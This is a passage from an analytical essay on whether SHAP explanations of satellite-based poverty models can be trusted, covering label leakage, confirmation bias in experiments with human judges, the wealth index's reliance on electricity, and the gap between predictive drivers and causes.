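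A model that relies on such broad contrasts should have trouble with places that differ from their surroundings, like a poor settlement beside a prosperous suburb. The Sri Lankan researchers compared each division's index with the average of its eight nearest neighbours. Errors were 10.8% larger in the third of divisions that differed most than in the third that differed least. This fits the expectation, but the evidence is modest, because the overall correlation between difference and error was weak (0.079) and the comparison doesn't separate poor enclaves from rich ones. Adding features that described how each division's satellite data differed from its neighbours' barely helped.

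Tan and colleagues argue that a poverty map's effective resolution is the scale at which its predictions remain accurate and meaningful, whatever the resolution of the input data. By that standard, a map with a value for every square kilometre may have an effective resolution no finer than a town.

### Villages without detectable light

*Under the Radar* (Kondmann and Zhu, 2021) offers a test of what night-time lights can contribute when cities are excluded. Kondmann and Zhu used lights to predict the share of poor households in 525,255 Indian villages. They left out cities because the satellite sensor saturates there. To avoid testing on neighbours of the training villages, they trained their models on 20 of India's 36 states and territories and tested them on the others.

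With lights as the only feature, a linear regression explained 11.8% of the variation in village poverty and a random forest explained 11.3%. Adding each village's latitude and longitude raised these figures to 18.8% for the linear regression and 32.0% for the random forest. The random forest gained more because it can divide the country into blocks and learn a typical poverty rate for each, whereas the linear regression can only raise or lower its predictions at a constant rate from north to south and from east to west.

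For the random forest, the coordinates added more than lights had explained on their own. They describe only a village's location, and they probably helped by standing in for broad regional differences in poverty. Lights would be easier to check, because an analyst would have a clear expectation about them, but they explain less. For longitude, the analyst would have only some knowledge of which regions are poor.

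Kondmann and Zhu give several reasons for the low scores, including the small size of the villages and the lack of variation in rural light. On the sensor's scale from 0 to 63, three-quarters of the villages had an average brightness below 5, and more than a quarter had no detectable light. A model that uses only lights has to make the same prediction for every village with no detectable light. An agency trying to reach the darkest tenth of villages would have to choose them from more than 130,000 tied at zero.

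Only other features can distinguish one dark village from another, because their brightness is identical. Since the models predict poverty and not wealth, the dark villages would form a dense group of blue dots on the positive side of a summary plot. That pattern fits the belief that dark places are poor, but only as a comparison of dark villages with bright ones. Among the dark villages, any differences in the SHAP value of lights come from interactions with other features or from the way the calculation fills in missing features.

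Lights can also differ between villages that are equally poor. Kondmann and Zhu matched villages where many people belong to scheduled tribes (indigenous communities that Indian law lists for affirmative action) with other villages of similar location, poverty, electrification and population. The models used lights and coordinates, and predicted poverty rates just over one percentage point higher for the tribal villages than for their matches. For villages with many members of scheduled castes, the predictions were 0.3 to 0.4 points lower than for their matches. These differences are small next to an average poverty rate of 35%, but they correspond to social group, and checking that the SHAP value for lights has the expected sign would not reveal them.

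Lights did somewhat better in Sri Lanka, where the researchers used a newer light sensor and included cities. The darkest quarter of divisions included 45% of the poorest quarter, compared with 25% for random selection and 83% for the random forest.

### Wider circles in the countryside

Features can also depend on urban status because of how researchers measure them. The DHS displaces rural clusters further than urban ones, so many modellers measure features over a wider area around the rural ones. *Big Data for Social Sciences* (2017) uses circles with a radius of 2 km around urban clusters and 5 km around rural ones, and records the minimum, maximum and mean of each continuous satellite measure within them. *Micro-Estimates of Wealth for all Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (2021) similarly averages over a 2 × 2 block of grid cells, each 2.4 km wide, around urban clusters and a 4 × 4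 block around rural ones.

It makes sense to use a larger circle for rural clusters. *Leveraging Compact Satellite Embeddings and Graph Neural Networks for Large-Scale Poverty Mapping* (2025) states that every displacement distance up to the limit is equally likely, so a 2 km circle around a rural cluster's published point would contain the true centre only about 40% of the time. But this means the survey's urban label determines the size of the circle, so the label may reach the model through the other features even if the researchers didn't include it as a feature.

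The wider circle covers 78.5 km² and the narrower one 12.6 km², a ratio of 6.25. How much this matters depends on the kind of feature:

- Counts grow with the area. With one shop per square kilometre everywhere, an urban cluster would have about 13 shops and a rural one about 79.
- A maximum can only stay the same or rise when the circle around a point widens, and a minimum can only stay the same or fall.
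- A mean has no built-in tendency to rise or fall, but it varies less from cluster to cluster because it averages over more ground.

Two clusters with identical surroundings, each 4 km from a brightly lit market square, can get different brightness values if one is labelled urban and the other rural. The urban cluster's narrow circle misses the square and the rural cluster's wide circle includes it, so the rural cluster gets a higher maximum brightness. A model could learn that a high maximum combined with a low mean is typical of a wide circle, and so of a rural and probably poorer place. This could give maximum brightness a negative SHAP value in some places, contrary to expectation. The model could similarly use shop counts as a sign of the circle's size as well as of the number of shops nearby. The leak could produce a mismatch with domain knowledge as easily as a match, and in both cases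 the analyst would be mistaking a measurement rule for a fact about wealth.

It is uncertain whether real models use this. In the DHS countries that Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock studied, features were averaged over more image tiles for rural clusters than for urban ones, and the researchers say it is difficult to tell how this affected accuracy. Rural features varied less, which could make villages harder to tell apart, but if averaging caused the lower variation, the features might also be more precise.

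Two of their results suggest that the circles are not the main reason models separate town from countryside so well. When they took a single tile from each place, which removes the effect of averaging, rural places still resembled each other more than they resembled urban ones. And in India, Mexico and the United States, where they used administrative areas instead of circles, accuracy also fell within the urban group, the rural group or both. Satellite images contain plenty of information about urban status even without the label, so a leak may not add much. It could matter more for a model whose inputs are a short list of counts and maxima.

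Cross-validation wouldn't expose a leak, because the held-out clusters also have survey labels and researchers size their circles in the same way. *Modeling Urban/Rural Fractions in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (2022) describes an urban cluster in Blantyre, Malawi, whose published point was displaced into the mountains. In cross-validation, features measured there would make the cluster look rural, but the model could still identify it as urban from its narrow circle. When the model maps places without a survey, this information is missing unless the analyst gets urban labels from another source and sizes the circles to match.

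An analyst can check for a leak by measuring each cluster's features with both circle sizes and comparing the trained model's predictions. If a village's predicted wealth changes a lot when only the circle size changes, its SHAP values partly reflect the circle size. Using one size everywhere removes the leak, but a 5 km circle in a city mixes rich and poor neighbourhoods, and a 2 km circle in the countryside often misses the village. Another option is to include the urban label as a feature, as Espín-Noboa and colleagues did with an urban/rural marker. SHAP may still attribute some of the label's effect to correlated features, but at least part of the effect of urban status can then appear separately in the SHAP plot.

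## Why agreement with expectations is weak evidence

An analyst who checked the invented town detector against domain knowledge would approve it, because bright places had positive SHAP values and dark places had negative ones. The analyst would approve a much better model, one that could also tell a poor village from a better-off one, for the same reason. Evidence supports a claim only to the extent that it would be less likely if the claim were false, and many bad wealth models would show this pattern almost as often as good ones.

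### How far a match should move an opinion

Suppose an analyst thinks a model is equally likely to be sound, in the sense that it can rank villages against villages and towns against towns, or to be a mere town detector. Suppose also that 95% of sound models would match the analyst's expectations, and so would 90% of town detectors. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model is sound after a match is

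P(sound | match) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) ≈ 0.51

The match raises the analyst's confidence that the model is sound only from 50% to 51%, because a sound model is just 0.95 / 0.90, or 1.06, times as likely to produce it as a town detector is. A test that 80% of sound models and 10% of town detectors pass would raise that confidence to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.05), or 89%. This test fails one sound model in five, but it is far more useful because a sound model is eight times as likely to pass it as a town detector is. The percentages are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

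Checking more features adds less evidence when the features are related. If ten features each gave independent evidence with a ratio of 1.06, ten matches would raise the probability to 63%. But lights, density, roads and 4G use are not independent. A model that has learned to recognise towns tends to get the signs of all these features right, so after nine matches the tenth is nearly certain.

The value of a match also depends on which fault the analyst wants to rule out. If a programming error had attached each wealth index to the wrong cluster, perhaps only 5% of the resulting models would match expectations. For an analyst who initially thought this error as likely as not, a match would raise the probability that it was absent from 50% to 95%. However, a model trained on scrambled data would also have an R² near zero on correctly labelled held-out clusters, so the analyst would probably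 already know about the fault.

At the extreme, an analyst who could explain any plot would report a match for every model, so the match would carry no information. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a paper on explanations of language models, requires any check to be able to refute the explanation.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. They argue that people can judge only plausibility, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness wouldn't need the explanation. They consider it dangerous to confuse the two, and they list Lundberg and Lee's original SHAP paper among the works that do. In their worst case, a judge sees a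 prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that is convincing but wrong about how the model reached it.

A wealth model can be sound or unsound, and its explanation can be faithful or unfaithful. A match is possible in all four combinations:

| Model | Explanation | When the check finds a match |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | Faithful | Usually, unless the expectations are wrong |
| Sound | Unfaithful | When the misplaced credit goes to another sensible feature |
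| Unsound | Faithful | When the model relies on sensible features but uses them badly, like the town detector |
| Unsound | Unfaithful | When the explanation hides the fault |

Slack and co-authors demonstrated the last combination in an experiment where discriminatory models looked fair. But the check can mislead even when the explanation is faithful. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a faithful explanation can describe the reasoning behind a wrong prediction.

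Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, draw up a similar table but sort models by whether their workings are plausible. A faithful explanation of an implausible model scores badly against prior knowledge. That case would include a wealth model that read the lettering on satellite photographs, but not a model that detects towns, whose workings are plausible even though it can't rank villages.

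They also show that a match may have little to do with accuracy. They trained a simple linear model to recognise handwritten digits and checked whether the pixel that contributed most to each prediction lay inside a box around the digit. It did for 100% of the images. They then made a second model, which nobody would build in practice, by changing the weights of the top-left pixel so that it always contributed most but added the same amount to every digit's score. This model chose the same digits as the first, so accuracy stayed at 79.51%, but the share of matches fell to 0%. The explanations were faithful both times.

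TreeSHAP computes exact values for tree models, so an analyst who has chosen a suitable value function has more reason to worry about misinterpreting the values than about errors in calculating them. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, argue that even a faithful explanation can mislead people who read a meaning into it that it doesn't have. One of their examples is a neural network built from named parts, one of which doesn't do what its name suggests. The Ugandan truck count is similar, because the detector counted some other objects as trucks.

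No single test settles whether an explanation is faithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls this an open problem for language models because the available tests rest on different assumptions and can disagree. Checking whether an explanation looks right is much easier, which may be why many researchers do that instead.

### How a match comes too easily

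Researchers who form their expectations after seeing the plot will almost always find that the model agrees with them. In the Philippine study, higher surface temperature raised predicted wealth, and the researchers explained that cities are warmer than the countryside. If it had lowered predicted wealth, they could have pointed to hot, dry farmland or to leafy suburbs. Either explanation would have been reasonable, so the model would have seemed to agree with domain knowledge whether temperature raised or lowered predicted wealth.

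Loose expectations make agreement weak evidence even when the analyst writes them down first. Suppose the signs of five features came out at random. If the analyst had predicted one sign for each, all five would match only 1 time in 32, or about 3%. If the analyst could explain either sign for three of them, only the other two could fail to match, and the chance of a complete match would rise to 1 in 4. An analyst could probably explain either sign for population density, since Algama and colleagues assumed in one of their rankings that denser places are poorer.

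Many analysts look for errors only when a result surprises them. An analyst might respond to a mismatch by retraining the model with a new random seed or a slightly different list of features, and stop as soon as the plot looks right. If each attempt is independent and has the same chance of a match as before, 99% of town detectors would match within two attempts, compared with 99.75% of sound models. The ratio of the two match rates would fall from 1.06 to less than 1.01. Readers of the published paper would see only the final plot. Investigating surprises is good practice, but analysts who do so should also investigate some expected results in the same way.

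The choice of features can decide part of the result before training starts. Hall and colleagues found that researchers in this field use domain knowledge mostly to choose features. If every feature was chosen because someone expected it to matter, the top-ranked feature will be an expected one, whatever the model has learned. A feature's SHAP values can still have the wrong sign, but the ranking is much less likely to contradict expectations.

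Researchers can also choose which predictions to show. According to *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, they often present individual examples that look reasonable but may be cherry-picked. With more than a thousand survey clusters to choose from, almost any model will have a few whose SHAP values look sensible.

### Experiments on explanations that fit people's beliefs

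*Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match* (Cinà, Fernández-Llaneza and colleagues, 2023) describes confirmation bias as believing an explanation just because it aligns with one's expectations. In its example, a clinician sees that an explanation highlights fat in the liver and assumes that the model has learned to detect fatty liver. The paper recommends that people state such a hypothesis precisely and score it instead of trusting their impression of a plot.

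Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, tested whether people trust a model because its explanation is faithful or because it fits what they know. They asked 22 computer science students and 22 doctors to imagine advising an organisation on which image classifiers to adopt. The classifiers distinguished male from female monarch butterflies, monarchs from a similar species, or pneumonia from a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. For each task, participants saw four explanations. Each highlighted a relevant or an irrelevant part of the image and came with a score rating it as very faithful or very unfaithful to the model. The researchers told participants that every model was 97% accurate.

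They also controlled who counted as an expert. They taught both groups to tell the butterfly species apart, but taught only the students to tell the sexes apart. They taught nobody to read the X-rays and relied on the doctors' training. The analysis of experts included only people who had correctly classified all four images in a task.

Participants' recommendations ran from −2 (reject the model) to 2 (recommend it). Among doctors judging X-ray models, highlighting the relevant area rather than an irrelevant one raised the average recommendation by 1.81 points when the explanation was faithful, and by 1.11 points even when the score showed that it was unfaithful. The second result is more worrying because an unfaithful explanation doesn't reliably show which area the model used. Faithfulness raised the doctors' average by 0.82 points when the area was relevant and 0.11 when it was irrelevant,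 but neither difference was statistically significant.

Experts in the butterfly tasks behaved similarly. In all eight comparisons among experts, a relevant area raised trust significantly, by 0.95 to 1.81 points, while faithfulness never had a significant effect. (The paper gives its significance threshold, corrected for 36 tests, as 0.0001, but 0.05 / 36 is about 0.0014, which fits the results it marks as significant.) The researchers also conclude that laypeople base their trust on faithfulness, but this is less secure because only one of the four comparisons testing it was significant.

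The experiment used made-up models and explanations and small samples, and nobody looked at a SHAP plot, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to poverty maps. Their direction is still a problem for anyone who hopes, like Watmough and colleagues, that local experts will make the maps more trustworthy. The people best able to judge whether an explanation fits the country may be the least inclined to check that it matches what the model does.

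*Trusting the Explainers* (2022) reports interviews with 21 university teachers about models that predict which students will pass a course. For each of two courses, the teachers saw three explanations and chose the one they agreed with most. One came from SHAP, one came from a related method called LIME, and one was deliberately wrong, with signs of passing switched to signs of failing. The wrong explanation was the favourite of 1 in 10 teachers, 4 in 10, 5 in 11 or 2 in 11, depending on the course. The researchers suggest that teachers chose whatever fitted their beliefs, which is plausible, but the direct evidence for it is thin. Before seeing any explanation, the teachers had picked the features they thought most important, and these agreed with their favourite explanation in only about 26% of cases.

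Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2021), in *Expl(AI)ned*, found that LIME explanations changed people's beliefs about which information was relevant, but asymmetrically, which they interpret as confirmation bias. The published version (2023) included real-estate professionals who estimated the listing prices of German apartments. Cinà and colleagues cite this version as evidence that the bias affects how people use explanations.

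Even people with machine-learning experience can find false explanations reasonable. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) surveyed 197 such people about a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Some saw genuine plots from SHAP or from a simpler type of model designed to be readable. Others saw plots in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. People who saw the scrambled plots were less confident that the model was reasonable than those who saw genuine ones, but both groups rated the explanations about equally reasonable and the model about equally ready for use. One participant who saw a scrambled SHAP plot listed the person's education, job, marriage and race and concluded that the prediction of a high income "makes actual sense".

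Most participants couldn't read the plots correctly. Only 1.9% could accurately describe the score axis of a dependence plot or its equivalent. More experienced participants read the plots more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model.

*Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) reports a later experiment in which 119 machine-learning practitioners, with or without such tools, explored a data set and answered questions about the data and a model. Those who relied on static explanation plots, including SHAP's, spent a fifth as much time on the task as those without tools, and their answers were 17% less accurate. Interactive tools did not solve the problem. The researchers attribute this to people stopping at the first answer that seems good enough, which a plot makes easy to find.

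It may help to present the case against a result as well as the case for it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measured what share of the AI answers people accepted were wrong. That share was lowest when the explanation covered both the strengths and weaknesses of an answer. The participants were judging answers from language models, but a poverty paper could easily do something similar by pairing each reason for a SHAP value's sign with a reason to doubt it.

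### What a mismatch can reveal

A mismatch is stronger evidence than a match. With the invented rates, 5% of sound models and 10% of town detectors would give a mismatch, so a mismatch would lower the probability that a model is sound from 50% to 33%. A match would raise it by only one point, though matches are more common. Wang and Wang argue that the purpose of explanations is to find mismatches between a model and prior knowledge, because developers can then correct the model.

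A mismatch with expectations can expose some faults that don't change measured accuracy. If a programmer reversed the wealth index, so that high values meant poverty, the error would affect training and held-out clusters alike, and R² would stay the same. But the SHAP plot would show bright cities as poor, and anyone who knew the country would notice.

Kaur, Nori and colleagues documented a subtler case. Before their survey, they gave 11 data scientists a similar income model and tested whether they would notice six common problems, four of which the researchers had planted in the data. To create one planted problem, they replaced the ages of 10% of the people earning more than $50,000 with 38, the average in the data, as can happen by accident when someone fills in missing values with the mean. This change caused a jump in the model's predictions at 38, which was visible in the plots. Four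 of the 11 data scientists became suspicious. One of the others noticed the jump but decided that it "makes sense", although they were "not sure why".

This supports the defence, with some reservations. The fault was planted, and the researchers counted any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for more testing as success. Even so, most participants missed it, and on average they noticed 2.5 of the six problems. The fault also affected the shape of the relationship, so an analyst who checked only that age ranked high and that older workers tended to earn more could have approved the model. The equivalent in a wealth model would be a spike at exactly the average brightness, caused by using that average to fill in missing readings for clusters that happened to be rich.

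A mismatch doesn't identify its own cause. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explanation methods, notes that an unreasonable-looking explanation may reflect a fault in the model or in the explanation method. The expectation may also be wrong. An analyst therefore has to consider several causes:

| What looks wrong | A fault that could cause it | A harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| Every sign is reversed | Someone reversed the wealth index | The model predicts poverty by design |
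| The contribution jumps at a single value | Someone filled in missing data with that value | Many similar places really share the value |
| One feature gets nearly all the credit | It contains part of the wealth index | The other features are weak |
| One feature has the wrong sign | An error in its units or coding | It is nearly a copy of another feature, or the country differs from the expectation |

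Checking the raw data will usually settle the first two, and sometimes the others. Dropping a feature just because its sign looks wrong leaves the cause unexplained and may remove a true relationship from the model.

Checking SHAP values against domain knowledge can miss leaked labels. It reveals a leak only if the leaking feature looks out of place or has a suspiciously large share of the total attribution. If the share of households with a television were a feature, it would have the expected sign and a believable rank, even though television ownership is part of the wealth index.

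### Are Shapley's guarantees enough for policy screening?

Xiao Han (2026) offers a different defence in *Explainable Machine Learning for Broadband Adoption Disparities*. The study uses 65 features, such as income, education and age, to predict how far home broadband subscriptions fall short of the national median in 83,359 US census tracts. Han responds to the objection that explanations computed after training are unreliable for high-stakes decisions about individuals. Han argues that Shapley's guarantees provide "sufficient faithfulness" for aggregate policy screening, where officials decide which areas to investigate and what to look for there.

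One of the study's own experiments supports this up to a point. The feature with the largest mean absolute SHAP value was the product of income and education, which Han had constructed. When Han removed all 14 constructed features of this kind and retrained the model, R² barely changed, from 0.533 to 0.534, and the top two features became income and the share of people who had not finished high school. The ranking of single features changed without any loss of accuracy, but income and education mattered most to the model both times. The explanation does seem faithful enough to support that broader claim.

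The screening's success doesn't depend on Shapley's guarantees, however, which would hold equally well for a model that selected the wrong tracts. Han ranks tracts by predicted shortfall, which doesn't require SHAP. The 10% of tracts with the largest predictions contained 38.0% of the national shortfall, compared with 35.2% when Han selected tracts by low income alone and 20.2% for a random selection. A perfect ranking would have reached 49.8%. These figures come from comparing predictions with actual subscription rates.

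Han also uses SHAP values more directly, sorting the tracts into three groups by which features drive their predictions, to suggest what officials might investigate in each group. A second sorting method produced substantially different groups, with an agreement of 0.29 on a scale where 1 means identical groups and 0 means chance-level agreement. Han calls the groups exploratory and acknowledges that credit can be divided among correlated features in more than one way. An official therefore needs more than exact SHAP values to determine whether a particular tract's problem is mainly poverty or remoteness.

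As often happens, the model was also less accurate where accuracy matters. Han's pooled held-out predictions had an R² of 0.568 across all tracts, but only 0.205 among tracts with below-median subscription rates. Part of the drop occurs because those tracts differ less from one another, and the model still ranked them moderately well (rank correlation 0.572). But a SHAP plot for the whole country wouldn't have shown the drop.

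Before training, Han had also removed 23 features, such as whether households had any internet subscription, because they nearly restated the outcome. Finding them required knowing what the features measured. A SHAP plot might not have revealed the problem, because the features would probably have ranked near the top with the sign everyone expects.

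## What a driver of the prediction says about poverty itself

Even if a wealth model predicts well, its SHAP values are faithful, and nighttime light is its top driver, that doesn't show that more light would make a village richer, or that people in bright places have cleaner water and more money to spend. Part of the link between light and the wealth index comes from what the index counts.

### Electricity in the feature and in the index

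*The DHS Wealth Index* (Rutstein, 2008) lists what survey interviewers usually ask about, including electricity, televisions, refrigerators, fixed and mobile phones, fans, microwave ovens and air conditioners. Most of these need a power supply, and villages with a power supply tend to be brighter at night. A model that predicts the wealth index from nighttime light is therefore partly predicting who has electricity and the appliances that run on it. Features that measure phone use similarly overlap with the question about phones.

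Ledesma and colleagues describe the Philippine index only as the first principal component of "a number of asset-based variables", so readers can't tell how much of it depends on electricity or phones. The International Wealth Index has fixed, public weights. According to Global Data Lab's *Computing IWI*, electricity is worth 8.1 of the 100 points, a television 8.6, a refrigerator 8.4 and a phone 7.1. A household that gets a connection and buys a television and a refrigerator gains 25 points, whether it paid out of a higher income or by selling its goats, which the index doesn't count.

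The DHS method calculates new weights for each survey, but electricity can matter just as much in a DHS index. In *The polychoric dual-component wealth index as an alternative to the DHS index*, Martel, Mbofana and Cousens (2021) applied the method to 60 items from a 2008 survey in Mozambique. Electricity got the largest positive weight, just ahead of television. Mobile phones and refrigerators were also in the top six.

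Because the index is a weighted sum of items, its covariance with any feature x splits exactly into one part per item:

Cov(x, s) = w₁Cov(x, z₁) + w₂Cov(x, z₂) + … + wₚCov(x, zₚ)

Suppose an invented index has ten standardised items with equal weights, and four of them need electricity. If light has a correlation of 0.6 with each of those four and 0.2 with each of the other six, the electrical items contribute 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 to the covariance and the rest contribute 6 × 0.2 = 1.2. Light would predict the index well and have the expected sign, but two-thirds of the covariance would reflect that places with electricity have electrical goods.

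This overlap makes a positive SHAP value for light weaker evidence about the rest of people's living standards than it seems. The overlap is not an error like a leaked label, because the satellite measures light independently of the questionnaire, and most people would agree that electricity is part of a decent standard of living.

Ledesma and colleagues also tried to predict three narrower outcomes. Their approach reached an R² of 0.66 for the wealth index, but 0.58 for toilet access (the share of households whose toilet is outside the home), 0.37 for the share with an improved source of drinking water, and 0.35 for the share of household heads with higher education. Earlier studies had found a similar drop. Features that predict the wealth index fairly well can therefore be poor predictors of access to improved drinking water or higher education. An official who treated the drivers of the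 index as the drivers of deprivation in general would be going well beyond the evidence.

The wealth index may be easier to predict for reasons other than its overlap with electricity. Shares from about 22 households per cluster are noisy. If 30% of household heads in a place have higher education, the share in a sample of that size could easily be 20% or 40%. An index that combines many items averages out some of this noise. If nearly every cluster has improved water, there is also little variation to predict. The researchers computed SHAP values only for the wealth index, so it isn't clear whether light and 4G use would also rank highest for water or education.

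### Herds, land and the urban bias

The index also favours forms of wealth that are common in towns. Rutstein, writing for the survey programme, explains that many rural areas have no public electricity, piped water or sewers, that some assets are useless without these services, and that the original index left out land and livestock, the main stores of rural wealth. Interviewers later began asking about both, but in 2008 the programme still did not use the size of landholdings or herds in the index, because these seldom apply in cities.

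In Bolivia's 2003 survey, the index averaged 0.61 in urban areas and −0.93 in rural ones, on a scale where the national standard deviation is about 1. Together with the spread within each group, these figures imply that the urban-rural difference accounts for about 52% of the variation in the index, so a model that only distinguished urban from rural areas could explain about half of it.

Much of this gap is probably real. Rutstein argues that in most developing countries, most people in slums and other poor urban areas are better off than most rural people, which is largely why people move to cities. But the index can exaggerate the gap. In the Mozambican survey, it placed 96% of the people of Maputo City in the richest fifth of the country and nobody there in the poorest three-fifths. It also gave negative weights to goats, sheep, pigs and chickens, so owning more of them lowered a household's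 score. These weights were close to zero, so herds had little effect on the score.

Rutstein proposed building separate urban and rural indexes and converting them to a common scale. Martel and colleagues found that the bias remained prominent after several such changes. Their own index adds a second principal component, which reflects rural wealth, and orders each item's categories from cheapest to most expensive. It gave all assets positive weights and agreed better with household spending.

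In a herding district with few roads and little light at night, the standard index may be low, the model may predict it correctly, and the SHAP values for light and roads may be negative, all as expected. These results don't establish whether the herders are poor, because neither the label nor the features include their animals.

The mismatch between assets and household spending can also be largest in places that are neither rich nor poor. In Sri Lanka, *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps* found that a division's asset and consumption-poverty ranks differed by an average of 12.8 percentile points among the richest and poorest divisions and 28.2 points in the middle third. A feature that helps a model rank these middle divisions by assets may be of very little use for judging how much people there consume.

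### Street lamps and power lines

A list of drivers can mislead someone deciding what to build. Suppose a simple model predicts a wealth index of 20 + 2 × brightness. A village with a brightness of 5 has a predicted index of 30. If the government installs street lamps that raise brightness to 15, the prediction rises to 50, even though no household owns anything new. The SHAP value of brightness also rises by 20 points, which accurately describes the model.

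A causal diagram, with arrows running from cause to effect, shows what happened:

- household wealth → brightness → predicted wealth
- street lamps → brightness

Brightness helps to predict wealth because richer households use more light. There is no arrow from lamps or brightness to household wealth, so changing them moves only the prediction. (Lamps might make a market safer and so raise incomes, but that would be a further arrow, and the model offers no evidence for it.)

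A power line is more complicated:

- power line → brightness
- power line → wealth index, because electricity is one of its items
- power line → income, perhaps
- nearby main road → power line
- nearby main road → income

A new electricity connection raises the wealth index by definition. It may also raise incomes if people use the power for workshops or cold storage. Or it may only change what they buy. Power companies also often connect places that were already doing well, so electrified villages can be richer than others for reasons unrelated to electricity.

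Suppose half of all villages lie on a main road and half are remote. Without power, roadside villages have an index of 40 and remote ones have 20. Power adds 5 points everywhere, but it has reached 80% of roadside villages and only 20% of remote ones. Villages with power then average 0.8 × 45 + 0.2 × 25 = 41, and those without average 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 20 = 24. A model with power as its only feature would learn a difference of 17 points, although the true effect is 5, and its SHAP values would be +8.5 for villages with power and −8.5 for those without.

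Adding the road as a feature would fix this example, because the model could then compare villages with the same access to a road. But an analyst rarely knows whether the features include every common cause. Adding features can also make things worse. If power raises incomes by attracting shops, a model that includes the number of shops will attribute part of the power line's effect to them.

A predictive model estimates E[Y | X = x], the average wealth Y of places with feature value x. Someone deciding whether to build a power line needs to know the line's average effect on wealth, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where Y(1) is a place's wealth with the line and Y(0) is the same place's wealth without it. Nobody can observe both values for one village, so a causal claim needs a study design that provides a credible substitute for the unobserved value.

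Few studies of satellite data have such a design. Sakamoto, Jerzak and Daoud (2024), in *A Scoping Review of Earth Observation and Machine Learning for Causal Inference*, screened 142 papers and found only 11 that used satellite data and machine learning to answer a causal question about society. The review lists several designs:

- In a randomised trial, chance decides which places get the power line, so the two groups differ beforehand only by luck.
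- In a difference-in-differences study, researchers compare changes over time. If connected villages go from 20 to 32 and unconnected ones from 20 to 27, the estimated effect is 12 − 7 = 5. This assumes that both groups would have changed equally without the line.
- In a study that relies on selection on observables, researchers compare places that resemble each other in everything they have measured. This fails if an unmeasured difference affects both wealth and who gets connected.

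Sakamoto and colleagues advise researchers to first name the intervention and the outcome, then draw a diagram of the confounders (the common causes of both), and only then ask what satellite images can measure. Training a wealth model and inspecting its SHAP values skips these steps.

Satellite features can still help answer a causal question without being causes. In a study of aid in Nigeria, researchers used images to estimate how likely each place was to receive a project, so they could compare places with similar chances. The images were useful for this because aid projects are often near cities, which are visible from space. Another team counted cars around Cebu in the Philippines to measure how traffic changed after a new airport opened. Car counts were the outcome in that study, whereas truck counts were a predictor in the Ugandan poverty model.

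Most of the 11 studies used images to fill in outcomes or other variables that nobody had surveyed. If the outcome is a model's prediction, the street-lamp problem can return even in a well-designed study. Write the predicted wealth as true wealth plus an error e. The estimated effect is then

E[Y(1) − Y(0)] + E[e(1) − e(0)]

The second term is the intervention's effect on the model's error. For the street lamps, the first term is zero and the second is 20.

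*Temporal Dynamics of Development Aid in Africa* seems to underrate this risk. It presents the predicted International Wealth Index as preferable to "a proxy that mechanically privileges visible infrastructure". That is a fair argument for the surveyed index, although the surveyed index also counts electricity. But the predictions come from a neural network trained on daytime and nighttime images, as *Chinese vs. World Bank Development Projects* explains, so a project that installs lights could directly raise a place's predicted wealth.

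### People and shops that nobody recorded

Some features measure both what is in a place and how well it is documented. If every town and village had ten shops, but volunteers had mapped eight of them in rich places and two in poor ones, a model would learn that places with more mapped shops are richer. The shop count would get positive SHAP values in rich places, as expected. An analyst might explain that shops open where people have money, even though rich places in this example have no more shops than poor ones.

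Facebook data raise the same problem. Ledesma and colleagues cite a survey in which about 58% of Filipino adults used Facebook, so the counts left out two adults in five, who were probably poorer on average. Using shares instead of counts doesn't solve this:

| | Adults | Facebook users | Users with 4G | 4G share of Facebook users | 4G share of adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented village | 1,000 | 50 | 40 | 80% | 4% |
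| Invented town | 10,000 | 6,000 | 3,600 | 60% | 36% |

The village scores higher on the share of Facebook users with 4G because only its best-off residents are on Facebook. Here, uneven coverage would push the association in the opposite direction from the one expected. In real data, the two effects could partly cancel, and the SHAP plot would show only the net result.

Phone records have similar gaps. Those in the Sri Lankan model leave out people without phones and may poorly represent people who share one. The researchers assigned records to divisions by the area around each phone mast. Masts are farther apart in the countryside, so a rural division's figures partly describe its neighbours. The researchers point out that adding up the neighbours' calls doesn't correct for the omission of people without phones.

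Gaps in map coverage can help a model predict poverty because they may be a reliable sign of it, but only while people keep mapping in the same way. If volunteers map a poor district thoroughly after a flood, its recorded shop count rises and the model predicts more wealth, even though residents have just lost property.

### When an aid agency can do without causes

A defender of these models could reply that an aid agency needs to know where poor people live, not what causes poverty. If an agency wants to give a fixed number of cash grants to the poorest villages, a good ranking is enough, whether darkness is a cause of poverty, a symptom of it or an accident of record-keeping.

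This holds as long as the wealth index measures the kind of poverty the agency cares about and the features still relate to it as they did when the survey took place. The street-lamp village shows how the second condition can fail. If the agency helps villages with a predicted index below 35, the village qualifies with a prediction of 30. After the lamps arrive, its prediction rises to 50 and it loses the grants, although it is as poor as before. A programme to light poor villages could remove many of them from the list at once. Officials who knew the rule might also leave the lamps switched off to keep the grants.

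A failed harvest can also make people poorer while the roads, roofs and street lights stay the same. Tan and colleagues warn that poverty can change faster than surveys are repeated. The Sri Lankan data date from 2012 and 2013, and the researchers say that later changes in phone use, prices and livelihoods may have altered the relationships their model learned. They don't claim that the model could find the poorest places today.

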